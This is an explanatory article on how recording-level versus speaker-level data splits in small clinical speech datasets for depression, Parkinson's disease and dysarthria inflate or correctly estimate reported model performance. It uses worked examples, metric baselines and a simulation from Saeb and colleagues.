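# Data splitting in small clinical speech datasets and its effect on reported performance

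## What does a small clinical speech dataset contain, and why is it split?

Data splitting divides a dataset into one part for training a model and another for testing it. Clinical speech researchers use it to find out whether a model can detect or grade an illness from a voice recording. They assume that a neurological, mental or physical problem that disturbs speech leaves a measurable trace in the sound. They have looked for traces of depression, Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and dysarthria, a group of motor speech disorders in which the speech muscles are weak or poorly coordinated.

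Many small clinical speech datasets contain a few dozen speakers with many recordings each, so a dataset with thousands of rows may describe only fifteen people. A "recording" here is one item that the model receives, whether a whole audio file or a segment of one. How researchers split such a dataset affects what the resulting score measures.

### From an interview to a score

*A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. Researchers choose a speaking task, record people doing it, attach a clinical label, turn the sound into numbers, train a model on those numbers and test it on data they held back. The task depends on the illness. Holding a vowel as long as possible tests breathing and the larynx, while describing a picture tests memory and word-finding.

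DAIC-WOZ is a standard collection of interviews for depression research. Each participant talked with an animated interviewer called Ellie and filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms. Participants who scored 10 or more are labeled "depressed". The label is therefore a self-reported screening result, and *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) accordingly treats the task as screening. Labels based on a clinician's diagnosis can also be wrong. Ng and colleagues cite evidence that the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease is wrong nearly half the time in the first five years. A model's test score therefore measures how well its predictions match the labels, including any labels that are wrong.

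Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 189 of these participants in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*. Of these, 56 were depressed and 133 were not, and each had one interview of 5 to 20 minutes. They removed the interviewer's voice and the background silence, then joined every five consecutive utterances into one segment. This gave 6,545 segments, about 35 per speaker. They labelled each segment according to whether its speaker was depressed, regardless of how the segment itself sounded.

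There are two common ways to turn a recording into the numbers a classifier needs. Acoustic features are measurements that people designed, such as the pitch of the voice, small irregularities in pitch (jitter) and loudness (shimmer), and the ratio of noise to tone. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) used two standard sets, one with 88 of these measures and one with 6,373. Learned embeddings are long lists of numbers produced by a neural network that has already trained on a large amount of other speech, and nobody chose what each number means.

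The simplest model Yeh and colleagues used starts with a network of the second kind, wav2vec 2.0, which produces a list of numbers for each short slice of a segment. They averaged these lists over time to get a single list x per segment, then passed it to a linear classifier. The classifier computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, and classifies the segment as depressed if the sum is high enough. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions fit the labels, and in some versions it also adjusts the weights inside wav2vec 2.0. The score measures how well the model's predictions match the labels on the test segments.

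### Few speakers behind many recordings

Three other datasets come up often in research on splitting. Two are in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive. The older of these, the *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008), contains 22 acoustic measures for each of 195 voice recordings. The repository lists 31 people, but Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, counted 32, of whom 24 have Parkinson's disease and 8 are healthy. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, found the same figures and identified each speaker from a code in the name column.

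The other UCI set comes from a six-month trial in which a device recorded 42 people with early Parkinson's disease at home. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009) reports around 200 recordings per patient, but the set's 5,875 recordings average about 140 per patient.

TORGO is a collection of dysarthric speech. According to the University of Toronto's *The TORGO Database*, it has eight speakers with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and seven controls. (Jouaiti and Ma report seven speakers with dysarthria and eight controls.) The speakers read words and sentences from a screen, repeated nonsense syllables and described pictures. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers twelve datasets, uses 9,416 recordings from these fifteen people.

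| Dataset | What the label says | Speakers | Recordings | Average per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Parkinson's voice data | Parkinson's or healthy | 32 | 195 | 6 |
| UCI telemonitoring | Severity of Parkinson's | 42 | 5,875 | 140 |
| DAIC-WOZ, as cut by Yeh and colleagues | Depressed or not | 189 | 6,545 | 35 |
| TORGO, as used by Bhalla and colleagues | Dysarthria or control | 15 | 9,416 | 628 |

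The number of recordings makes a dataset look large, but it is partly a matter of choice. If Yeh and colleagues had joined ten utterances instead of five, they would have had about half as many segments from the same 189 people. For a question about people, such as who has Parkinson's disease, extra recordings of the same speaker add much less than extra speakers. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that standard methods that assume independent rows do not apply to another of its voice datasets, because the 240 rows come from 80 subjects with three rows each.

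Researchers can keep track of who is speaking only if the file identifies each speaker. Fanatirashidi (2025), in *Parkinson's UCI data set*, republished the 195 recordings but removed the patient identifiers as "non-informative" for diagnosis. Someone working from that copy alone cannot reliably tell which recordings came from the same patient.

Clinical speech datasets are small mostly because recording each person takes a lot of work. For TORGO, researchers attached sensor coils to the tongue, lips and jaw, and a speech-language pathologist assessed the motor function of every speaker with dysarthria. Ng and colleagues report that studies of dementia often work with only tens to hundreds of minutes of speech in total. Datasets can also shrink after release. UA-Speech, another dysarthria collection, began with nineteen speakers with the disorder and now has sixteen; the University of Illinois'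 *UASpeech* attributes the loss to withdrawn permission, corrupted data or both.

Some collections are larger. The Speech Accessibility Project offers 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 participants to those who sign a data use agreement (*Conduct research through the project*). Arora and Tsanas (2021), in *Assessing Parkinson's Disease at Scale Using Telephone-Recorded Speech*, collected voice recordings from 1,078 people with Parkinson's disease and 5,453 controls over the ordinary telephone network. COVID-19 Sounds, one of the datasets in SpeechDx, has 36,116 participants, who used an app that asked them to report their own infection status. Large datasets were easier to collect when researchers did not need a controlled recording room or a specialist's assessment, but many clinical questions require both.

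### Why researchers keep some data back

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit its training data almost perfectly by learning incidental details of those particular recordings. This is called overfitting, and an overfitted model does well on the data it learned from but badly on new data. Small speech datasets make overfitting more likely. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-Speaker Dysarthria Detection During Awake Craniotomy*, Kanthila, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dysarthria in patients who were awake during brain surgery. They described each of their 2,706 usable clips with 3,323 numbers, so there were more numbers per clip than clips.

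Only data that played no part in building the model can expose overfitting, so researchers commonly split a dataset into three parts. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) uses 60% of the data as a training set to fit the model's weights, and 20% as a validation set only to pick the best of several saved versions of the model. The last 20% is the test set, on which the researchers evaluated each configuration exactly once. Testing only once matters because someone who checks the test score after every change, and keeps the changes that raise it, is slowly fitting the model to the test set without ever training on it.

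A single test set wastes scarce data, and in a dataset of fifteen speakers it might contain three. Many researchers therefore use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, called folds, train a model on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. With k = 5, this produces five models, each trained on about four fifths of the data. Every item gets an out-of-fold prediction, which comes from a model that did not train on that item. Researchers then average the k scores or compute one score from all the out-of-fold predictions together. When a dataset had no official split, Bhalla and colleagues used five folds if it had few speakers and a single 70/10/20 split if it had many.

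A researcher still has to decide which recordings go into which fold. They can shuffle all the recordings, or keep each speaker's recordings in the same fold.

Testing in this field often seems to go wrong. Ng and colleagues looked at 59 speech-based classifiers for Alzheimer's disease and found that reported accuracy tended to fall as the dataset grew, although more data should make a model better. They blame leakage of test information into training, developers' freedom to try many analyses, and the habit of publishing only the models that do well. A correlation across published studies cannot separate these causes.

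### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can mislead because a model that ignores the voice can still score well. Answering "not depressed" for everyone in DAIC-WOZ would be right for 133 of 189 speakers, or 70%. In the older UCI set, answering "Parkinson's" every time would be right for 75% of speakers. The score from always giving the most common answer is the baseline for judging any result.

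F1 looks at one class, usually the ill one. It combines precision (of the cases the model called ill, the share that are) with recall (of the cases that are ill, the share the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "not depressed" finds no depressed speakers, so the F1 for the depressed class is 0. But F1 depends on which class counts as positive. In the UCI set, where people with Parkinson's are the majority, always answering "Parkinson's" gives an F1 of 0.86. Yeh and colleagues report macro F1, which averages the F1 of both classes. Always answering "not depressed" on DAIC-WOZ would give a macro F1 of about 0.41.

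Accuracy and F1 require a threshold, the numerical output above which a model classifies a case as ill. AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing or a constant output gives 0.5, no matter how rare the illness is.

Accuracy and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the surgery recordings, 22% of the usable clips were dysarthric, so a model that labels every clip as not dysarthric has an accuracy of about 0.78. One of Kanthila and colleagues' baseline models had an accuracy of only 0.63, but its AUROC was 0.61, so its output carried a little information about which clips were dysarthric.

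When the label is a number, such as a severity score, researchers often report R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of the mean)

A perfect model gets an R² of 1, and predicting the mean of the test labels for every patient gets exactly 0. A model that does worse than this gets a negative value, even though the name suggests a square. The mean absolute error also measures how close predictions are to the labels, but in the units of the scale. On the telemonitoring data, where the label is the clinician's total on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS), Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that always predicting the average of the training patients gives a mean absolute error of 8.91 points. A model needs a lower error than that to show that the voice measures help.

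### Labels that belong to the speaker and labels that change

A speaker's diagnosis does not change during a typical study, so every recording of a person with Parkinson's disease has the label "Parkinson's". The 195 rows of the UCI set therefore contain only 32 separate diagnoses, one for each speaker. Anyone who recognized the speakers and knew their diagnoses would label every recording correctly without hearing any sign of illness.

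Other labels vary within a speaker. Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the example of disease severity, when the same person is recorded in both mild and severe states. *Improved Estimation of Parkinsonian Vowel Quality through Acoustic Feature Assimilation* uses vowels from 51 patients both off and on levodopa, a Parkinson's drug. Bhalla and colleagues include a German stuttering dataset in which annotators labelled each of 5,597 three-second clips from 37 people, since a person who stutters also speaks fluently much of the time.

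The surgery recordings are an extreme case. Surgeons stimulate the brain electrically during the operation to map it, which can briefly disturb speech. A neurosurgeon labelled each three-second clip, and two speech experts reviewed the labels. Kanthila and colleagues started with 4,281 clips from 11 patients, and the share labelled dysarthric ranged from 4.8% in one patient to 48.7% in another. Because this share was below half for every patient, someone who knew only the speaker's identity would be right most often by always answering "not dysarthric", but would miss every dysarthric clip.

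A label that varies within speakers can still be partly predictable from the speaker's identity. On the published counts, ranking all the clips only by their patient's overall rate of dysarthria gives an AUROC of about 0.71, because the rates differ so much between patients.

The telemonitoring scores fall between these cases. UPDRS scores change over six months, but the values between clinicians' assessments are linearly interpolated, so two recordings a patient made a day apart usually have almost the same label. In this respect, the data are closer to a set of diagnoses than to the surgery clips.

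## How do random, speaker-independent and leave-one-subject-out splits differ?

Splitting a dataset requires separate decisions about what to keep together as one unit and how many times to repeat the split. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that people easily confuse the two, and that even an elaborate set of folds is wrong if it splits the data by the wrong unit. In clinical speech research, the unit is usually either the recording or the speaker.

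The three schemes are easiest to compare on a single invented dataset of 30 speakers, 20 with Parkinson's disease and 10 without. Each speaker made 6 recordings a month apart, for a total of 180.

### Splitting by recording

In a random hold-out, the researcher shuffles all 180 recordings without regard to who is speaking, puts 126 (70%) in the training set and the other 54 (30%) in the test set, then trains one model and scores it once.

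As a result, almost every test recording comes from a speaker the model has already heard. Each speaker made five other recordings, and the speaker is new to the model only if all five also landed in the test set. There are 53 test places left for the other 179 recordings, so the chance of this is

(53/179) × (52/178) × (51/177) × (50/176) × (49/175) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. On average, three or four of the five are in training. Fewer than one random split in fifty would leave even one of the 30 speakers out of training entirely.

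In random five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the 180 recordings and divides them into folds of 36. Each model now trains on 144 recordings, so the overlap is greater and the chance that a test speaker is new falls to about 0.02%. At the extreme, a researcher can hold out one recording at a time and fit 180 models, each trained on all five of the test speaker's other recordings. Stratifying the folds by diagnosis does not prevent the overlap, because it balances the labels without keeping each speaker's recordings together. Repeating the procedure with new shuffles does not prevent it either. As Baygin and colleagues explain, repetition makes a score depend less on one arbitrary division of the data, but it cannot correct the choice to split by recording instead of by speaker.

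Researchers can use a random split without deciding to. According to *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide to the popular Python library scikit-learn, the library's usual function for making a training and a test set cannot take groups such as speakers into account. Its basic k-fold function takes consecutive rows unless the user asks it to shuffle. If the example file were sorted by speaker, each fold of 36 rows would happen to contain six whole speakers, but shuffling would scatter each speaker's rows across folds. A paper that reports only "five-fold cross-validation" could therefore mean either a speaker-independent split or a random one.

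### Splitting by speaker

For a speaker-independent hold-out, the researcher shuffles the list of speakers instead of the list of recordings. In the example, 21 speakers go to training and 9 to test, each with all of their recordings. The two sets again contain 126 and 54 recordings, but now no test speaker appears in the training set. If each person had made only one recording, this scheme and the random one would be identical, as Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) note in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*.

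Grouped k-fold applies the same rule to cross-validation. With five folds:

1. Shuffle the 30 speakers and deal them into five folds of six.
2. Train a model on the 144 recordings from 24 speakers.
3. Test it on the 36 recordings from the other six.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the test set once, which takes five models.

Every recording then has an out-of-fold prediction from a model that did not train on its speaker.

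In real datasets, the number of recordings per speaker can vary widely. Tasnim, He and colleagues (2026) obtained between 1 and 54 recordings per person in a study of depression, anxiety and stress in 40 young adults, *Personalized vs. population-based speech models for multi-dimensional mental health prediction*. Folds with equal numbers of speakers can then have very different numbers of recordings. By default, the grouped splitter in scikit-learn is designed to balance the number of recordings across folds. If the user turns on shuffling, it is designed to balance the number of speakers instead.

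Shuffling the rows of a dataset before repeating grouped k-fold may not produce different folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the UCI Parkinson's voice data ten times before applying the default grouped splitter, and got the same folds of speakers every time. The splitter assigns speakers by how many recordings they have, regardless of row order. They had to use a different splitter, with its own shuffling turned on, to get ten distinct divisions.

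When there are few speakers, assigning them to folds at random can produce a fold with only one diagnosis. In the example, there is about a 31% chance that at least one of the five folds has no healthy speaker, which leaves AUROC undefined for that fold. Stratified grouped k-fold avoids this by putting four speakers with Parkinson's and two without in each fold. The balance is often imperfect because each speaker's recordings have to stay together. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* uses this method to divide 122 participants into groups of 75, 24 and 23 for training, validation and test. The test group has 6 participants with depression and 17 without.

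Researchers who grade severity can also balance the speakers by including one from each severity level in the test set. *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025) describes this approach, which for one dataset meant training on eight speakers and testing on four, in 81 combinations.

Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) is grouped k-fold with as many folds as speakers. In the example, each model trains on 174 recordings from 29 speakers and is tested on the 6 recordings from the remaining speaker. This requires fitting 30 models, which can be slow. *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques* (Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi) reports that, on a set of Parkinson's voice recordings, LOSO took 31 minutes and stratified grouped ten-fold took just over one minute. Both schemes keep training and test speakers separate,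 but they differ in how much data each model trains on and in how stable the score is.

"Leave-one-out" can mean two things. Tougui and colleagues use it to mean holding out one recording, which leaves the speaker's other recordings in the training set. *Clinical Decision Support Using Speech Signal Analysis*, a review of research on neurological disorders, uses it to mean holding out one participant. The review reports that 14 of 72 studies did this.

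Each speaker's recordings also need to stay together when researchers set aside validation data to tune a model. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) uses about 20% of the training speakers for validation in each fold. In the example, that would be five of the 24, leaving 19 to fit the model.

### Splitting by time, and personal models

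Some tools are meant to follow patients whose earlier recordings the clinic already has. To test such a tool, a researcher can train on the earliest four of each speaker's six recordings and test on the latest two, which gives 120 training recordings and 60 test recordings. Every test speaker is also in the training set, but only through earlier recordings.

A personal model is trained on recordings from only one speaker. The example would need 30 such models, each trained on four recordings and tested on two. Personal models make sense only when a speaker's label changes between recordings, because a speaker with a fixed diagnosis has the same label in every recording. Tasnim and colleagues therefore kept only participants with at least three sessions above a symptom threshold and at least three below it. That left 19 of their 40 participants for depression, 15 for anxiety and 17 for stress.

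Tasnim and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The population model, tested by LOSO, learned only from other people's recordings. The individual model learned only from the participant's own recordings, using three-fold cross-validation. The hybrid started from the population model and then trained further on two thirds of the participant's recordings. The folds were not in time order, so the individual and hybrid models could learn from recordings made after the ones they were tested on. Tasnim and colleagues defend this by arguing that symptoms fluctuate instead of progressing steadily, though they plan to use time-aware tests in future. The defence is weak for recordings made three days apart, because a depressive episode can last for weeks.

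*Take it Personally* (2026), which studies emotion using pulse signals instead of speech, has a cleaner design because it tests three models on the same data. It divides each participant's data by day and uses the later days for testing. The "cold start" model trains only on other people, the "personal" model only on the participant's earlier days, and the "general" model on both. In the 30-speaker example, these models would train on 174, 4 and 178 recordings respectively. All three would be tested on the same two recordings, so any difference in their scores would come from the training data.

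A model can also adapt to a speaker without retraining. *Meta-Learning Approaches for Speaker-Dependent Voice Fatigue Models* (Polle, Norbury and colleagues, 2025) trained models to estimate how long shift workers had been awake. At test time, a model received some labeled recordings from a new speaker, then made a prediction for another recording from that speaker. With six or seven labeled recordings, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.78 for detecting fatigue, compared with 0.68 for a model that did not adapt to the speaker.

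Polle and colleagues shuffled the recordings because workers recorded themselves before and after each shift, so their labels tended to alternate. A control model given no voice information reached an AUROC of 0.92 on alternating sequences by learning this pattern. Shuffling removed the shortcut, but it also meant that some of the "previous" recordings were made later.

The table applies each scheme to the 30-speaker example.

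| Scheme | Models | Training data for each model | Test data for each model | Test speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70/30 hold-out | 1 | 126 recordings | 54 recordings | Almost all known |
| Random five-fold | 5 | 144 recordings | 36 recordings | Almost all known |
| Speaker-independent 70/30 hold-out | 1 | 21 speakers, 126 recordings | 9 speakers, 54 recordings | New |
| Grouped five-fold | 5 | 24 speakers, 144 recordings | 6 speakers, 36 recordings | New |
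| LOSO | 30 | 29 speakers, 174 recordings | 1 speaker, 6 recordings | New |
| Split by time | 1 | First 4 recordings of all 30 speakers | Last 2 recordings of all 30 speakers | Known, recorded later |
| Personal model, split by time | 30 | First 4 recordings of one speaker | Last 2 recordings of that speaker | Known, recorded later |

### Matching the split to the intended use

Saeb and colleagues argue that test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the patients a clinic will see. They distinguish diagnosis from prognosis. A diagnostic model is used on new people, so the test speakers must be absent from the training data. A personal prognostic model predicts the future state of a known patient, so that patient's earlier data belong in the training set and the later data in the test set. If a model will be used at another hospital, the researcher should hold out whole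 sites.

Gaël Varoquaux put the distinction in mathematical terms in a published exchange about their paper, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Cross-validation estimates an expected error, meaning an average over the training sets a researcher might have collected and over the new data the model might meet. Let z be the speaker, x a recording, y its correct label, f the trained model and L the size of the error. The two cases are then:

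error for a new speaker = E_train E_z E_(x, y | z) [ L(y, f(x)) ]

error for a known speaker z = E_train E_(x, y | z) [ L(y, f(x)) ]

E means "the average over". The expression for a new speaker averages over z, so it is marginal with respect to the speaker and describes how the model performs on people in general. To estimate it, all of a person's recordings must be on one side of the split. The expression for a known speaker is conditional on z, so it describes how the model performs on a particular patient, given that patient's past. To estimate this, the patient's recordings should be on both sides.

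A random split also puts recordings from the same patient in both the training and test sets, but it ignores the order in which they were made. In the example, about 76% of test recordings would have at least one later recording by the same speaker in the training set. Saeb and colleagues point out in their reply that the model would then be using information from a patient's future to detect that patient's illness. The problem is especially clear in the UCI telemonitoring data because its severity scores are interpolated. Training recordings from just before and just after a test recording would have scores on either side of the correct one.

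A random split most closely matches the task of filling in missing labels for people already in the dataset. It does not match diagnosing new patients, whose recordings would not be in training, or monitoring known patients, whose future recordings do not exist yet. Max Little, who reviewed the original paper, agreed that models can exploit a speaker's identity but objected to making speaker-independent splits a general rule. He argued that the right scheme also depends on how the data are distributed.

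A random split does not always give the more favorable score. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026), which studies language collected from the same people over time, reports an average error of 0.520 under a traditional split and 0.455 when tested on future days from the same people. The two test sets covered different days, so some of the difference may come from some days being harder to predict.

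Papers sometimes cite a result that supports one use of a model as evidence for another. *Adaptive regression model for Parkinson's disease diagnosis from speech signals* credits its method with "excelling at within-subject longitudinal monitoring" because errors were lower when it split the telemonitoring data by recording. That conclusion would need a test that trained only on recordings made before the test recordings. Under leave-one-subject-out, the average error on the total severity score was 9.12 points, slightly worse than the 8.91 that Datta and Miranda Soberanis got by always predicting the average.

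In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026) review voice studies of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Some of these studies try to tell patients from healthy people, while others track whether a known patient has got worse. Tracking compares patients with themselves, which holds their age, sex and usual voice constant, so it is a very different task from screening strangers. Kafentzis and Arvaniti conclude that success at tracking patients does not support screening people without a diagnosis.

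Tracking change does not always require the patient's own data in training. *xHD-Vox, an Automated Speech Model for Estimating Motor and Cognitive Scores* describes a model for Huntington's disease that was tested on repeated visits by participants who were not in the training data. This is the right test for a clinic that will use the tool on new patients and follow them over time. The choice of split depends on whether the clinic will have labelled recordings of a patient before it relies on the model.

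A researcher may also need to separate speakers and dates. In the example, this could mean training on the first four recordings of 24 speakers and testing on the last two recordings of the other six speakers. This stricter test uses less data, with only 96 recordings for training and 12 for testing in each fold.

Testing on new speakers may not be enough if patients will be in a different state when the tool is used. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Telemonitoring of Heart Failure using Personalised Speech Dynamics*, recorded 225 patients on admission to hospital and after treatment. They trained on 180 patients and tested on the other 45, and their best model was 99.7% accurate at telling improvement from deterioration. They also kept recordings from after discharge for a separate test of whether patients had needed to return to hospital. The best accuracy on that test was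 72.9%, lower than the roughly 79% they would have got by always answering "stable". Besides its timing, the later test differed in that the changes in patients' condition were subtler and the labels came from readmissions, but it was closer to the home monitoring the tool was meant for.

### Different segments can come from the same speaker

A single interview can supply dozens of different segments, all in the same voice. Training and test sets that share no segments can therefore still contain the same speakers, though researchers sometimes treat such sets as independent.

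Yeh and colleagues split the segments from each of 38 speakers into two halves and used one half as the test set. In the condition they call "repeated diagnosis", they put the other half in the training set, so the two sets shared all 38 speakers but no segments. In the condition they call "initial diagnosis", none of the test speakers were in the training set. "Repeated diagnosis" is a generous name because each participant gave only one interview, so the model was trained on other parts of the same conversation, with the same label. At a real second appointment, the patient's depression, voice and microphone might all have changed.

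Segments can also overlap. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* cuts speech into three-second windows that start every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their audio. A random split of these windows could put the same audio in both training and test sets. The paper avoids this by keeping all of a participant's windows on one side of the split.

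Removing that overlap solves only part of the problem. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) tests this on other medical signals recorded over time. With randomly chosen windows, one neural network had an error of 0.123. Its error rose to 0.139 when the training and test windows came from the same recordings but shared no data, and to 0.196 when whole patients were held out. Shared data accounted for less than a quarter of the total increase for this model, and for roughly a quarter to a half for the three others. These figures come from a single random seed, but all four models did worse on new patients than on new windows from patients in the training data.

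Dysarthria studies often split data by word. *A Multi-modal Approach to Dysarthria Detection and Severity Assessment* (2024) includes a setting that trains the model on 355 words and tests it on 100 others spoken by the same people. It also includes tests on new speakers, with both training words and new ones. Word overlap and speaker overlap need separate checks because a test set can avoid one and still have the other.

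### Two meanings of "speaker-dependent"

Many papers call any test with speaker overlap "speaker-dependent". *Classification of Depression and Its Severity Based on Multiple Audio Features* uses the term for a random 80/10/10 split in which the same people appear in training and test. *Comparative analysis of GAN-based augmentation pipelines for Parkinson's hypokinetic dysarthria severity detection* also uses it for a test with shared speakers. In *Speaker-Independent Dysarthria Severity Classification using Self-Supervised Transformers and Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a speaker-dependent split has the same people saying different words in training and test, and the paper warns that such a split cannot show how a model would perform on new patients.

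Elsewhere, "speaker-dependent" describes a model deliberately fitted to one person, either by training it only on that person's recordings or by adapting a general model to them. Polle and colleagues use the term in the second sense. Their test speakers are absent from training, and the model adapts to each one using only the labelled examples it receives at test time.

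## Why can a model score well by recognising the speaker?

When a speaker has the same diagnosis in every recording, a model that recognises the speaker can also give the right label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues call this problem identity confounding. It can occur without names or speaker codes, because a model trained only to predict the diagnosis will often give a test recording the label of the most similar training recordings. Under a random split, those usually come from the same person.

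### Four people and one measurement

Saeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with four imaginary people, each of whom always walks at the same speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. A model has to detect the disease from walking speed, using ten records per person.

Suppose the model has to classify one record of the slower healthy person after training on the other nine. All nine have a speed of 0.4 and the label "healthy", and nobody else walks at that speed, so the model classifies the record correctly. The same is true for the other three people, so a random split gives an accuracy of 100%.

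If the test person is absent from training, the model has to rely on a general pattern, such as patients walking more slowly. This works for the fast healthy person and the slow patient but fails for the other two, so Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50%. The exact figure depends on the model. The four people alternate between patient and healthy when ordered from slowest to fastest, so a model that copies the label of the person with the closest speed would get all four wrong, though it would score 100% under a random split.

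The invented example below uses voice pitch instead of walking speed. Each speaker's recordings stay within 5 Hz of their usual pitch, so any recording is closer in pitch to the same speaker's other recordings than to anyone else's.

| Speaker's usual pitch | Diagnosis | Closest other speaker | Label copied if the speaker is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 Hz | Parkinson's | 150 Hz | Healthy (wrong) |
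| 150 Hz | Healthy | 120 or 180 Hz | Parkinson's (wrong) |
| 180 Hz | Parkinson's | 150 Hz | Healthy (wrong) |
| 240 Hz | Healthy | 180 Hz | Parkinson's (wrong) |

In real recordings, a speaker's average pitch also changes little from one recording to the next. *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?* (2026) compared recordings of the same people doing similar tasks and found an intraclass correlation of 0.966 for average pitch, which means that roughly 97% of the variation came from differences between people rather than between one person's recordings. The correlation fell to about zero after an adjustment for each speaker's own average and spread. This fall is largely automatic because the adjustment removes the differences between people that the correlation measures, so 0.966 is the more informative figure.

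Other voice measures are less steady than pitch. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, pitch was the only measure whose intraclass correlation reached 0.75 from a single speech sample. Jitter reached that level only when the researchers averaged two or three samples. A model that combines dozens of measures can still recognise a speaker, because several weak cues together can be distinctive.

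### A simulation with separate speaker and disease effects

To find out which properties of a dataset make the two splits disagree, Saeb and colleagues generated artificial data from an equation:

y(s, r, n) = a·β(s) + b·u(s, n) + c·v(s, r, n) + d·ε(n)

Here y is the value of measurement n in recording r from speaker s. It is the sum of four terms:

- **Disease, a·β(s).** β is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person. With a set to 0.5, patients are on average 1 unit higher than healthy people on every measurement.
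- **Speaker, b·u(s, n).** u is a random number that stays the same in all of a speaker's recordings, like a naturally high voice. A larger b makes speakers differ more from one another.
- **Recording, c·v(s, r, n).** v is a new random number for every recording, like the effect of a cold or a tired voice. A larger c makes one speaker's recordings differ more.
- **Shared offset, d·ε(n).** ε has one value per measurement, which is the same for everyone. It is easy to mistake for noise, but it cannot help or hinder a classifier because it shifts patients and healthy people equally.

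The random numbers all come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The equation shows why the speaker term can matter more than the disease. Saeb and colleagues used ten measurements, for which the average squared distance between two recordings is:

same speaker: 20c²

different speakers with the same diagnosis: 20c² + 20b²

different speakers with different diagnoses: 20c² + 20b² + 10

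When b is 2, the difference between two speakers adds 80 to the distance and the disease adds only 10, so the recordings are easiest to sort by speaker. The same may be true of depression. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) found consistent differences between speakers in the pitch, timing and similar qualities of their words, but no correlation with severity larger than 0.044 among the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants.

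Saeb and colleagues simulated between 4 and 32 people, half of them patients, with 100 recordings each. They set d to 0.1 and varied b and c separately from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. For each combination, they trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on half of the data and tested them on the other half, once with a random split and once with a speaker-independent split. They repeated this procedure ten times. They also tested every trained model on ten new people generated from the same equation. The error on these new people is what a clinic would see, so the more accurate split is the one whose error estimate is closer to it.

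Both splits gave low errors when b and c were small, because the disease then stood out. Raising c increased the error, especially under the speaker-independent split. The splits differed most in how their errors responded to b. With few people, raising b alone sharply increased the speaker-independent error but not the random-split error, because nearly everyone in the random split's test set was also in its training set. The speaker-independent error was close to the error on the ten new people, while the random split greatly underestimated it.

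The gap between the splits narrowed as Saeb and colleagues added more people. They explain that each person is harder to identify from the same ten measurements in a larger group. Even so, the random split still underestimated the error with relatively large groups. The largest group they simulated had 32 people, as many as the UCI Parkinson's voice dataset.

The equation suggests that the gap also narrows because more speakers make the disease easier to learn. With m patients and m healthy people in training, the chance difference between the two groups on any one measurement has a standard deviation of b√(2/m). If b is 1, this is 1.41 with one person in each group, which is larger than the true disease difference of 1. With eight in each group, it is 0.5. A model trained on very few people therefore cannot distinguish a sign of the disease from a chance difference between the groups.

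Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw a similar decline in real smartphone voice recordings. Models relied less on speaker identity in a group of 240 people than in groups of 42 or 22. The group of 240 also had fewer recordings per person, with a minimum of 10 instead of 50 or 100, which could account for part of the decline.

The simulation assumes that the disease shifts every measurement by the same amount in every patient, whereas real patients have different symptoms. It also assumes that speakers differ only in their averages. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) uses other artificial data to show that identity confounding can have several causes. Two speakers may have the same average pitch, but one speaker's pitch may vary much more. A person's recordings may also resemble those made just before and after them. Identity confounding could therefore occur in real data even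 when speakers' averages are similar.

### When the label is not fixed

Saeb and colleagues also compared the splits on real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, going upstairs and going downstairs. The phone's motion sensors provided 10,299 records, each with 561 measurements from a 2.56-second window. The task was to identify the activity. Everyone did all six, so knowing who the person was did not reveal the answer.

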